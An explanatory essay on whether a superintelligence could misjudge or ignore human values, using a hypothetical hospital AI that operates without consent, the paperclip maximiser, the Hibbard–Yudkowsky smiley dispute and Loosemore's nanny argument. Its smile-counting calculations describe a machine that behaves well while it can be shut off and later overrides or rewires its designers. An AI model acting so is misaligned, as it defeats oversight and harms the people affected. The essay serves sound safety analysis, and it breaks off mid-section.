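# Could a superintelligence reason well about everything except human values?

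## What would it mean for a machine to be irrational about human values?

Value alignment is the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Some research on it concerns superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as an intellect that far outperforms human minds "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021). This definition allows for exceptions, and human values are an obvious candidate. A system might surpass people at prediction, planning and science and still repeatedly misjudge what people care about.

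A machine can go wrong about human values in several ways, and the word "irrational" fits some of them much better than others. An example helps to tell them apart.

### The hospital that does not ask

A hypothetical system runs all the hospitals in a city. It plans the operating lists, reads the scans and predicts outbreaks before the city's epidemiologists do. Since it took over, waiting times and deaths have fallen. It also treats patients without their consent. A man who comes in with a broken wrist wakes up to learn that the surgical robots have also removed a growth from his neck. The growth needed to come out, but nobody had asked him whether to remove it.

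Perhaps the system is ignorant of the fact that patients care about consent. Its makers trained it on scans, blood tests and survival figures, which don't record whether patients want to be asked. It tries to give patients what they want, and as far as it can tell, they want to get well. Reading patients' complaints would correct its mistake.

Or the machine might have all forty thousand complaint letters and reason badly from them. It takes anger about an operation for a symptom of illness that further treatment should relieve. It quickly revises its expectations when a drug trial contradicts them, but explains away patients' reactions that do the same. Since it reasons well about everything else, this is domain-limited irrationality. More letters wouldn't help, because it would make the same bad inference from each one.

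A third possibility is that the system predicts which patients would have refused and how angry each will be, and is nearly always right. It uses these predictions to decide how many people should handle complaints. Its goal is the lowest possible death rate, regardless of consent. The system is indifferent to consent, and it already knows anything we could teach it about its patients.

Finally, the system may have studied the case for consent and be able to state it better than the hospital's own ethicists can. It has concluded that the case fails because frightened people choose badly, and deferring to them leads to deaths without enough benefit to make up for the loss. It does not ask for consent because it thinks asking is a mistake. Unlike an indifferent system, a system that disagrees in this way might change its practice if given a good enough argument, but it is also possible that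 the system is right.

### Three standards of rationality

Which of these machines is irrational? Philosophers use the word for more than one standard, and the standards give different verdicts.

Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing effective means to whatever final goals one has, where a final goal is something pursued for its own sake. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationality, instrumental* (2012) gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking, for whom it would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no such step. The standard takes the goal as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) points out that two people who disagree about whether a goal is worth pursuing can still agree that it is irrational to intend the goal, believe that some step is necessary for it, and not intend the step.

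Epistemic rationality means forming and revising beliefs as the evidence warrants. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, whose definitions appear in the course handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), describes it as believing what one's evidence strongly supports and not believing what the evidence makes improbable. A rational belief can still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells John Broome's case of Lois, who doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but eating it would not be irrational, because she has no evidence of the danger. Likewise, the ignorant hospital system is not irrational if it lacks the relevant evidence.

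The system that misreads its letters is more like another character in the same entry, a baseball fan who believes that the Orioles will win today because she overestimates the strength of her evidence. Her beliefs need not contradict one another. The hospital system's theory that angry patients are ill patients could likewise be consistent with everything else it believes, so an engineer who searched it for contradictions might find none.

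The remaining standard, which philosophers argue about, is whether an agent responds properly to the reasons for having one goal rather than another. This is usually called substantive rationality. The term also covers responding to evidence, but few people dispute that part, and only the part about goals matters for the table below. Ordinary speech seems to recognise such a standard. The philosopher Daniel Fogal calls it irrational to spend one's life memorising telephone numbers. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a person who devotes a life's energy to counting blades of grass in a field, at the expense of health and relationships. He attributes to Kant, Derek Parfit and Amartya Sen, among others, the view that rationality requires valid ends and that this person therefore falls short of it.

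There are two kinds of opponents. Some accept instrumentalism, which Fehige's *Instrumentalism* defines as the claim that our choice of means can be more or less rational "but our ends themselves can't". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the label "Humean", after David Hume, to the thesis that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality. Others, including Broome and T. M. Scanlon, accept that people have better and worse reasons for what they do, but don't call it irrational to fail to follow those reasons, because they take rationality to be coherence among one's attitudes. They can say that the indifferent hospital system ought to ask its patients and still deny that it is irrational. How much of this second disagreement is verbal is unsettled. Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, describe the slogan that rationality is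 about responding to reasons as once taken for granted, then widely rejected, and "now enjoying a resurgence".

Put together, the standards sort the four hospital systems like this:

| Version | Irrational instrumentally? | Irrational epistemically? | Irrational in its goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No | No, if the evidence was out of its reach | No |
| Domain-limited irrationality | Not in matching means to its beliefs, though false beliefs spoil its plans | Yes | No |
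| Indifference | No | No | Disputed: yes, if every agent has reason to care about consent and rationality includes responding to it |
| Disagreement | No | Only if it weighed the arguments badly | Disputed: it depends on whether the case for consent is sound |

Only the system that misreads its letters is clearly irrational by at least one standard. The indifferent system is probably the one most patients would fear, yet it meets both standards that nearly everyone accepts.

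A machine that judged it ought to ask for consent, and then did not ask, would have a different fault that is easy to confuse with these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* gives the human example of someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should go back to work on a paper. This is traditionally called akrasia, or weakness of will. A machine with this fault would be acting against its own judgment, and an observer could say so without knowing whether consent really matters.

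### What people value and what is worth valuing

Judging whether the dissenting system is mistaken requires taking a position on whether doctors should ask, which is a different question from whether patients want them to. Surveys, records and good psychology provide direct evidence about what people value, but what is worth valuing is a normative question. Gabriel applies this distinction to AI, arguing that nobody can work out what ought to be done just by studying what people do or already believe, because those people could be mistaken.

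The Moral Machine experiment collected the intuitions of millions of people about whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. Gabriel and Ghazavi report that people in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of people of higher status. A system that predicted this result exactly would have described those people's intuitions correctly, but it would not have learned from this that a car should steer towards the poor.

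In the hospital example, ignorance and domain-limited irrationality are therefore errors about the descriptive question, while disagreement is an answer to the normative one. The indifferent system gets the descriptive question right and doesn't need to consider the normative one, because it can pursue a low death rate without deciding whether patients are right to want what they want.

The normative question may also have no answer that better reasoning could find. Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what any agent wants or believes. On that view, the dissenting system is right or wrong much as it would be about the dose of a drug. Bostrom (2003) writes in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and weighing evidence, a superintelligence would be better at it than people are. If ethics is such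 a matter, the system's disagreement would be some evidence against the people it disagreed with. If not, "mistaken about what is worth valuing" has to be explained some other way, perhaps in terms of what people themselves would come to accept.

### Two meanings of "human values"

Even the descriptive question of what humans value is ambiguous, because "human values" can mean what people now say and choose, or what they would endorse on reflection. Suppose every patient in the city, on admission, taps "I agree" on a tablet without reading the page. Judging by the taps alone, we would conclude that these patients don't care about consent. But they may care a great deal a week after an operation that nobody told them about.

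*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a person may click a link without benefiting from it and without the choice reflecting what they value. Gabriel lists reasons to distrust the preferences that behaviour reveals. People act on addictions, do not know what a choice will do to them, or adapt to their circumstances. He cites Sen's observation that someone who has had a life of misfortune may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone who grew up in better circumstances. Patients from a district where doctors never asked anyone anything may not think to demand to be asked, and a system that learned from their silence would wrongly infer that they did not want to be.

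The obvious repair is to ask what people would want if they were informed and reasoned well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the alignment of superintelligence, proposed in 2004 that AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to being the people they wish to be. Bostrom had suggested letting the machine estimate how people would judge an outcome after very long and careful deliberation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) makes a more modest proposal. It defines values as the criteria people use in choosing that matter to them not merely as means to something else. An interviewer can then ask people about choices they have actually made and how their values affected those choices. A patient who stayed with a slower clinic because its doctors explained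 things, and who wanted the explanations for their own sake, has revealed one of these values.

A machine could be accurate about values in one of these meanings and badly wrong in the other. A system that learned from the taps would predict future taps very well but misjudge what patients endorse on reflection. Or suppose the people of the city would, after long thought, prefer to leave such decisions to a reliable machine. A system that acted on this forecast today would be right about their reflective values while overriding nearly everything they now say. To the man with the missing growth, it would look like a system that could not read its letters, and he would have no easy way to check, because nobody can observe the result of reflection that has not happened.

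The values people would hold after reflection also do not automatically settle what is worth valuing. Gabriel cites Hume's view that someone could be fully informed, reason well about how to achieve their ends, and still have any end, including harming themselves or others. What people would endorse after reflection is only a fact about people, unless their endorsement is what makes a thing worth valuing.

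### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known claim in this area is the orthogonality thesis, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." This means that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids "rationality" because some philosophers use it in a "normatively thicker" sense that includes sensitivity to reasons for having the right goals.

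The qualification "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also limits the claim to what is logically possible, and does not say that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, on which an agent with any given achievable goal is possible, from a strong form, on which pursuing the goal is no harder than the goal itself requires. Both forms are descriptive claims about which minds are possible and imply nothing about which goals are good.

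The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom described it in 2003 as a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. A well-meaning team could build one by making a large mistake in designing its goal system, and it would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

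In the terms of the hospital example, the paperclip maximiser is a case of indifference. According to Arbital, a maximiser that takes a person apart for raw material doesn't disagree with that person about the value of human life, because it works out only how many paperclips each action would produce, never what human life is worth. Philosophers disagree about whether its goal is nonetheless a mistake that enough reflection would correct.

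The thesis does not say that a superintelligence could be ignorant of human values or reason badly about them. An indifferent superintelligence might be ignorant of some of them, since, as Bostrom notes, an agent has no general reason to seek knowledge that is of no use to its goals, and a paperclip maximiser might have little use for the finer points of medical consent. Bad reasoning is harder to reconcile with superintelligence. Bostrom counts prediction as part of intelligence, so a system that keeps mispredicting its patients is to that extent less intelligent, and his 2003 definition of superintelligence also required superiority in "general wisdom, and social skills". Some critics object that arguments about superintelligence switch between a broad sense of the word, like that one, and a narrower sense that covers only skill at finding means. But in a parenthesis in the 2012 paper,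 Bostrom allows, without developing the point, that an agent could be superintelligent without having full instrumental rationality in every domain.

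## Wouldn't a superintelligence know what we meant?

People who hear about the paperclip maximiser often object that the story contradicts itself. To overpower humanity, a machine would have to predict what people will do, including how they will try to stop it. A machine that understood people that well would almost certainly notice that its makers never wanted the earth turned into paperclips. They conclude that a machine that understands its instructions is safe, and that one too stupid to understand them is also too stupid to be dangerous.

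The doubtful part of this objection is the assumption that a superintelligence that understands its instructions will be safe. But the researchers who first argued about the objection spent much of their time instead on whether a machine could tell a smile from a picture of one.

### Tiny smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed building machines that love people. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a superintelligence might search them for loopholes. Instead, engineers would train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into a more complex machine as its source of reward, so that it learned to do whatever made people happy. In the same article, Hibbard warned that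 a machine built to maximise average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people.

Yudkowsky thought the proposal could fail in a more basic way, because the recogniser's output could rise without anybody being happier. In May 2003 he wrote on a mailing list that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the goal. The machine would seem to behave well until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that an intelligent mind's model of the world would connect happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends. His example was a baby, who starts out liking warmth and milk and comes to love its mother. He added that he loves the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but never thinks of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

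It's a good example, but it can support either side. Hibbard's conduct suggests that he wants his wife to be happy and that the sound matters to him as a sign that she is. Whether a machine would also come to pursue happiness rather than the sign of it depends on what its reward continues to measure.

By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to smiley faces. In a draft of the chapter later published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling human faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley in the same class. If it did, a superintelligence with that network hard-wired into it might cover the galaxy with molecular smileys. Hibbard's response, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), is the classic short statement of the objection. He wrote that the example assumes a machine intelligent enough to control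 the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a smiley from a human face.

The two men argued more carefully in the emails they exchanged that June. Hibbard pointed out that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than people are, and that tiny smileys would certainly not fool it. Yudkowsky replied that telling two images apart is a different ability from deciding whether they belong in the same class. Any system can tell a photograph of a smiley from a photograph of a face, since the two files contain different digits, but nothing in the files determines whether the two should be classed together.

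In his example, the training data consists of three human smiles marked "plus" and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus". Later the system encounters two more human smiles and three smileys, along with some galaxies and nanofactories. One rule puts only the human smiles in the plus class, and another also includes the smileys. Both rules fit all fifteen training examples, so more computing power won't help the system choose between them.

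*Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky's later essay on the dispute, illustrates this with a story that may be apocryphal. Army researchers train a network on 100 photographs to spot camouflaged tanks, and it then sorts another 100 without a mistake. The Pentagon tests it and finds that it does no better than chance. The network has learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the weather in the researchers' photographs happened to match whether a tank was present. Yudkowsky remarked in his email that if the researchers had wanted a weather detector and got a tank detector, they would have thought that stupid too.

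Hibbard disagreed. He wrote that people agree almost unanimously about what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as they do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. By then he had given up hard-wiring in favour of a design in which one set of processes keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, guided by people's agreement, while another set learns how to act. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem to recognising agreement, because tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement.

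Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could learn to tell smileys from human faces as people do. This is an ordinary prediction task, and a machine that failed at it would be less intelligent. But the machine's reward comes from whatever recogniser its makers installed, which may be much cruder than the machine's own understanding of faces. Hibbard favoured reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward, and described it as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means. If the two are separate, a better understanding of faces improves only the means. Even a perfect recogniser would leave open whether smiling faces were the right goal, and Yudkowsky later noted that the machine might fill the galaxy with real smiling faces.

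### Loosemore's nanny

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore took Hibbard's side and tried to turn the complaint into a proof. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacked a scenario in which a superintelligence with the goal of making people happy puts all of them on a dopamine drip. If a person proposed this, he observed, we would question that person's sanity. However, he insisted that his argument needs no premise about human values or morality, because the fault he had found was one of logic. It goes roughly like this:

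1. A superintelligence knows that its reasoning is fallible. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and limited resources force it to cut searches short.
2. It concludes that the drip is the best way to make people happy.
3. Its programmers tell it that this conclusion comes from a design error and violently conflicts with what they intended.
4. By its own lights such errors happen, and the programmers' protest is strong evidence that one has happened here.
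5. It carries on regardless, and so treats its conclusion as beyond doubt.
6. This contradicts what it knows about itself, and no coherent superintelligence could tolerate such a contradiction.

Loosemore calls the assumption behind the fifth step the "doctrine of logical infallibility". A system with this doctrine can hold uncertain beliefs, but once it has reached a conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning may have produced a silly result.

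Loosemore found the doctrine in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), a chapter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a "Golem Genie" that enforces whatever moral theory people give it throughout the universe. One of its properties is "literalness", which means that it recognises only precise specifications of rules and values and violates common sense. "Recognises" is ambiguous here. If the genie can't understand an imprecise remark, Loosemore is right to wonder how it became so powerful. If it understands the remark but acts only on the precise rule, his complaint doesn't apply. The rest of the chapter supports the second reading, since it describes the machines simply as very capable of achieving their goals, whatever those are.

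A longer version of Loosemore's paper, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), adds an argument about the machine's past. If the nanny ignores overwhelming evidence of a mistake this time, it probably did the same throughout its "childhood", and then it is hard to see how it became superintelligent. Loosemore expects that a machine with this flaw would either remain too weak to threaten anyone or notice the flaw and recommend its own redesign.

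### Two kinds of mistake

Loosemore's argument works against a machine whose conclusion about happiness is a belief about what its programmers meant. Suppose the nanny aims to do what its programmers intended, and has inferred that by "happy" they meant "full of dopamine". Their protest is then evidence that it misunderstood them. A nanny that ignored this evidence would be reasoning badly, like the hospital system that took angry letters for a symptom of illness, and there would be reason to doubt its other conclusions too.

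Now suppose that the nanny's goal is to raise the amount of dopamine in human brains. It correctly believes that the drip will do this, and it also believes the programmers when they say that they wrote the wrong goal. These two beliefs don't conflict. A nanny that understood its own fallibility would check its dosages many times and perhaps run a trial, but its goal would give it no reason to ask whether dopamine was the right thing to raise. In his fourth step, Loosemore treats "design error" as though it always meant a false conclusion, but it can also mean a goal that the designers regret. In the second case the nanny is indifferent to what they meant, even if it knows that it is fallible.

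In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky argues that people imagine a "ghost-in-the-machine", an agent with good sense of its own that reads the programmers' code, sees what they must have meant and ignores the mistakes. He had put it more bluntly to Hibbard in an email of 6 June 2006, *Re: Two draft papers*: "The AI *is* the code." Whatever examines the machine's goal and finds fault with it is also part of the machine, so somebody has to build or train it.

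Rob Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013) makes the same point with a story about a wish. A man asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up standing in a heap of ashes. He reasons that this can't have happened, because the machine was smart enough to understand him, powerful enough to help, and not built to hate him. He has overlooked the possibility that it knew what he meant, perhaps better than he did, but gave this no weight.

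### Eight billion smiles

A machine can understand what its makers want and still choose as if it didn't. Suppose it picks whichever plan would produce the most smiles, as counted by its built-in recogniser. Plan A makes everyone on earth smile, which scores 8 billion. Plan B manufactures 10²⁰ (a hundred billion billion) tiny faces, each of which the recogniser counts as a smile. The machine picks plan B, even though its world model, the part that represents and predicts how things are, predicts with 99.9% confidence that the designers would object.

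Plan B scores 12.5 billion times as high. The machine correctly predicts the objection with 99.9% confidence, but that prediction isn't part of the score, so the result would be the same if the machine were completely certain.

The prediction does matter while the designers can still switch the machine off. Even if plan B yields nothing when they do, it has the higher expected score unless its chance of success is below about one in 12.5 billion. If the machine put the chance lower than that, it would choose plan A, and its designers might conclude that they had built it well. This is why Yudkowsky expected the failure to come late. Early on, the system can't cover the galaxy with smileys, so nobody gets the chance to mark such cases as wrong. Later, the designers' frowns count for little against so many tiny faces. Knowing what people want can therefore change how the machine collects smiles,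 but it can't make the machine aim at something else unless the goal refers to what people want.

The natural remedy is for the system to take the predicted objection into account when it chooses a plan, but how it does this matters a good deal. In the table, there is a 0.1% chance that the designers would object to plan A.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count smiles | 8 × 10⁹ | 10²⁰ | B |
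| Count smiles, then subtract a trillion times the probability of an objection | 7 × 10⁹ | just under 10²⁰ | B |
| Count smiles only if nobody objects | about 8 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁷ | B |
| Reject any plan with more than a 1% chance of an objection, then count smiles | 8 × 10⁹ | rejected | A |

Only the outright veto protects the designers. A trillion-point penalty is far too small. It would have to be slightly more than 10²⁰ points, and even then a plan for 10³⁰ faces would outweigh it. Under the third rule, the machine gives plan B a 999 in 1,000 chance of scoring nothing but picks it anyway, because the remaining chance is worth more in expected points than every smile on earth.

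Even with the veto, the outcome depends on how the rule is worded. Suppose that in plan C, the machine first rewires the designers' brains so that they like tiny faces. C passes if the rule blocks only plans that the designers will object to once the plan is complete. It fails, along with B, if the rule blocks any plan that the designers as they are now would object to if given a full description.

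Loosemore and Yudkowsky disagreed about almost exactly this case. Loosemore proposed "checking code" that compares the machine's goals with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called a similar idea extremely good, but warned that it might be easier for a machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code to rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains first. In the longer paper, he says that a trivial change in priorities, putting the check ahead of efficiency, rules out the whole scenario.

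The table partly supports him, since the rule that works isn't long or unusual. But two of the three rules that take objections into account still choose the tiny faces, and a sensible person could write either of them.

Bensinger argues that programmers can't rely on a superintelligence to pick the right rule for them, because they have to write the rule for an early version of the system, before it understands much about people. By the time the system could tell them what they should have written, it will already be choosing by the rule they did write. They could add an instruction to adopt their real intentions once it is clever enough to work them out, but they would have to express that instruction correctly too, and anyone who could do that reliably would already have solved the problem.

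This assumes that the machine understands what its designers meant too late for them to use that understanding. Researchers later disputed the assumption, after language models learned a great deal about what people mean while still under their makers' control. But the calculation doesn't depend on when the machine gains that understanding. If a machine chooses plans by a fixed goal function and uses its world model only to make predictions, it can know exactly what its makers meant and still pick plan B. Hibbard's and Loosemore's objection fails for that kind of machine.

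### Many weak constraints

Loosemore would answer that nobody should build that kind of machine, and perhaps that nobody could. He calls the design "Canonical Logical AI". It stores knowledge in units that each stand for something identifiable in the world, and uses logical rules to combine them into statements that are true to some degree. A separate component stores the machine's goals as more statements and looks for actions that maximise expected utility, a measure of how good the outcomes are by the machine's standard. One badly written goal statement can spoil everything the machine does.

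He recommends an alternative called "swarm relaxation". Its units don't have to represent anything in particular, and meaning may lie only in patterns across many of them. Each unit keeps adjusting its state to fit many weak constraints linking it to the others, until the whole system settles into an arrangement that fits most of them reasonably well. Goals work the same way as thoughts, so a great deal of context affects every choice.

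Loosemore's system would not explicitly add up points, but a tally illustrates the idea. A nanny might have ten thousand constraints, each contributing at most one point. The dopamine drip gets the full point for pleasure but does badly on thousands of constraints about consent, friendship, work and what people say when asked. More dopamine can't make up the loss, because pleasure has already reached its maximum. The smile counter had no such limit, so the number of smiles could outweigh everything else.

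This is a real advantage, but it protects only what the constraints cover. Ten thousand constraints on blood chemistry would not protect a patient's right to refuse treatment. Loosemore's evidence for the design is that about seven billion human beings are examples of it, while no working logical system has general human-level intelligence. But some people understand very well what others want and ignore it. He also acknowledges in the longer paper that nobody has yet built a complete artificial system with this design.

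The objection has more force where a system uses the same learned concepts to describe the world and to choose its actions. Suppose the smile counter loses its built-in recogniser and instead scores each plan by its best estimate of the probability that the designers would accept it. Plan A now scores 0.999 and plan B scores 0.001, because the prediction that made no difference before is now the score. If the designers protest that the machine has misunderstood them, it uses the protest to improve its estimate, which guides its next choice. Anyone who claims that this machine would predict its designers' wishes very accurately and still misread them would have to answer Hibbard's objection by explaining how.

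Even if a superintelligence shares our concepts, its training must also make it favour what they describe. A con man uses the same concept of trust to understand his victims and to decide what to tell them, and understanding trust better makes him more dangerous.

Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022) doubts that a machine could become superintelligent before people had given it goals. The column argues that human intelligence is closely tied to goals and values, a sense of self and a particular culture, so a generally intelligent system would more likely develop goals through its own upbringing. If so, the smile counter is a poor model of any superintelligence people are likely to build, and refuting the objection for that machine tells us less than it seemed to. But the column's evidence comes from psychology and neuroscience, which have mostly studied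 humans and other animals and can't rule out other designs. Someone can also grow up to understand other people's values without sharing them.

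## How could we tell misunderstanding from disagreement?

The man who lost the growth on his neck writes to the hospital system to say that it should have asked him first. All four versions of the system would reject his complaint, whether out of ignorance, bad reasoning, indifference or disagreement. He can't tell from the rejection alone which version he is dealing with, so he doesn't know whether to send more letters, call an engineer or prepare an argument.

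Suppose a man complains about an operation and the system replies that it was "good". He will think this contradicts his complaint. But if the system uses "good" to mean whatever lowers the death rate, its statement may be true, and he could accept it without withdrawing his complaint.

### Davidson's principle of charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how anyone could interpret a speaker from scratch. The difficulty is circular, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. We can't know what a speaker's sentence means without knowing what she believes, or know what she believes without knowing what her sentence means. Davidson's solution was to assume that most of what she believes is true and work out her meanings from there. He called this the principle of charity, and he thought no interpretation could do without it.

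Lillehammer's *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* divides the principle into two parts. Coherence requires us to find the speaker's thoughts mostly consistent, and her actions sensible given her beliefs and desires. For example, she can't think that Harry is a bachelor unless she also thinks that he is an unmarried man. Correspondence requires us to assume that she responds to roughly the same features of the world as we would. If she says a word whenever it rains, we take the word to be about rain, although any number of stranger meanings would fit what we have heard.

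People can therefore disagree about one thing only if they agree about many others. Suppose the hospital system denies that consent matters, and we then discover that it thinks consent is a liquid the pharmacy keeps in a fridge. We would conclude that it was talking about something else. To disagree with the patient about consent, it has to agree with him about many other things, including what consent is.

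Davidson applied the same reasoning to values. He expected people who had all the non-evaluative facts right, and who fully understood one another, to agree on their basic values. He also argued that a dispute about values is genuine only if the two sides share criteria that settle who is right, so a difference we can't trace to ignorance or confusion isn't a real one. If he was right, any system that seemed to disagree with us about values would be ignorant, confused or talking about something else.

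Lillehammer accepts Davidson's theory of mind for the sake of argument, and concludes that it guarantees agreement only on a core of basic and mostly formal values, such as respecting logic and taking all the evidence into account. Davidson put fairness, justice and social welfare a long way from this core. Outside it, competent speakers can disagree even about the criteria for applying a value. Communists, liberals and the Taliban all believe in justice, but knowing this doesn't help them settle what justice requires. A single strange desire doesn't prevent interpretation either. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who wants a saucer of mud, and Lillehammer argues that we could interpret such a person if the rest of their attitudes were coherent.

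An interpreter who watched a paperclip maximiser for a week would have little trouble working out its goal. The maximiser believes that steel is hard and that people sleep at night, and it chooses sensible means to its goal. It even wants some things we want, such as electricity and factories that don't burn down. The principle of charity therefore limits how incoherent an interpretable mind can be much more than what it can want.

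The theory of mind behind the argument is also controversial. David Lewis considered a similar account of mind and value and called it "intelligible and interesting, but too good to be true". Engineers might also be able to build a machine that nobody could interpret. Davidson might deny that it had values at all, but it could still act, for example by removing things from people's necks.

### Moral Twin Earth

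Charity can also make a disagreement disappear. An interpreter who looks for the meaning that makes most of the hospital system's statements true will probably translate its "good" as "lowers the death rate", and then the system no longer contradicts the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) traces this difficulty to Richard Hare, who in 1952 imagined groups of people who apply "good" to quite different things but all use it to commend. Their words seem to pick out different properties, yet they still seem to disagree. Hare concluded that moral disagreement is a conflict between commands rather than beliefs.

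Richard Boyd, who thinks that moral facts are natural facts, argued instead that "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of the word, much as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew any chemistry. On his view, people can apply "good" very badly and still be talking about the same property.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked this account in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, which Freiman (2014) sets out in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*. Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth. Its people use "good" and "right" to judge actions and decide what to do, and they usually act on those judgments. In the thought experiment, consequentialist properties regulate these words on Earth, so that, roughly, people call an act right when it has the best results. On Twin Earth, deontological properties regulate them, and people call an act right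 when it conforms to certain duties. The two populations differ in this way because Twin Earthlings feel guilt more strongly and sympathy less strongly than we do.

On Boyd's account, the two peoples mean different things by "good" and so don't disagree. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly wrong. They compare the case with Hilary Putnam's earlier story about a planet where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. Once a visitor from Earth learns this, she stops objecting when the locals call it "water". But an Earthling who learns that duties regulate the Twin Earthlings' use of "good" will still insist that they are wrong about what people should do.

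Boyd's defenders have several replies. Merli's *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the story is underdescribed and loses its force once somebody fills in the details. It also proposes that the two sides could mean different things by "good" and still disagree about what to do, because their conflict may lie in the last "ought" before action. Others suggest that the two sides are arguing about which property "good" should stand for, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same puzzle then arises about "should". Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, answer another critic, who tried to explain the intuition away.

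A machine that called a harmful act "good" could therefore be disagreeing with us even if its word tracked a different property. Philosophers can't settle whether there would be a single claim that it believed and we rejected. But if it used the word as we do, to decide how to act and to tell others how they should act, its attitudes would at least conflict with ours.

### The pebble sorters

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species that cares most about making correct heaps of pebbles but can't say what makes a heap correct. A great leader once declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more before later generations scattered them all. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957 until a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

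The reader can see that the Pebblesorters like prime numbers, though they can't see it themselves. Neither 91 (7 times 13) nor 1,957 (19 times 103) is prime. When the Pebblesorters argue with each other about 91, one side has made a mistake, and arithmetic shows which. Their dispute is like one between two people who share a standard but apply it differently.

The Pebblesorters are about to build artificial intelligence. Most of them aren't worried, because they are sure that a mind the size of a planet would see which heaps are correct. They think that if the great leader had built a machine to make heaps of 91, it would have noticed the error and rewritten its own goal.

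Such a machine would notice that 91 isn't prime. It would also work out that the Pebblesorters care about primes, perhaps before they realized it themselves. But 91 is part of its goal and being prime isn't, so it has found no error in its goal. If it calls its heaps "correct", it means only that they are the kind it makes. The machine and the Pebblesorters agree about the arithmetic and about what each of them is trying to build, so they have no facts to dispute.

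One commenter on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* wrote that a machine able to talk to the Pebblesorters would naturally end up with a morality similar to theirs. Another replied that the first commenter was clever enough to see that a heap of 8 is incorrect, and asked whether he would now devote his life to prime-numbered piles.

In both stories, a word tracks different properties for two groups, yet only the Twin Earth story feels like a disagreement. This is probably because of how the groups use the word. People on both planets use "good" to settle what anyone should do, and they expect others to listen. The heap machine uses "correct" as a label. If it began telling the Pebblesorters that they ought to build heaps of 91 too, and gave them reasons, its case would look much more like Twin Earth.

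We could therefore test the hospital system by telling it that when people call an operation good, they mean partly that the patient agreed to it. A system that uses the word as a label can accept this correction as easily as the visitor accepts that XYZ isn't H₂O. It will report that the neck operation wasn't good in that sense, but still schedule the next one. A system that disagrees will object that the operation was good and that people are wrong to require the patient's agreement. The next patient is at risk in both cases, but the remedies are different.

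### Testing the hospital systems

Four more tests could help, and each of them catches something different.

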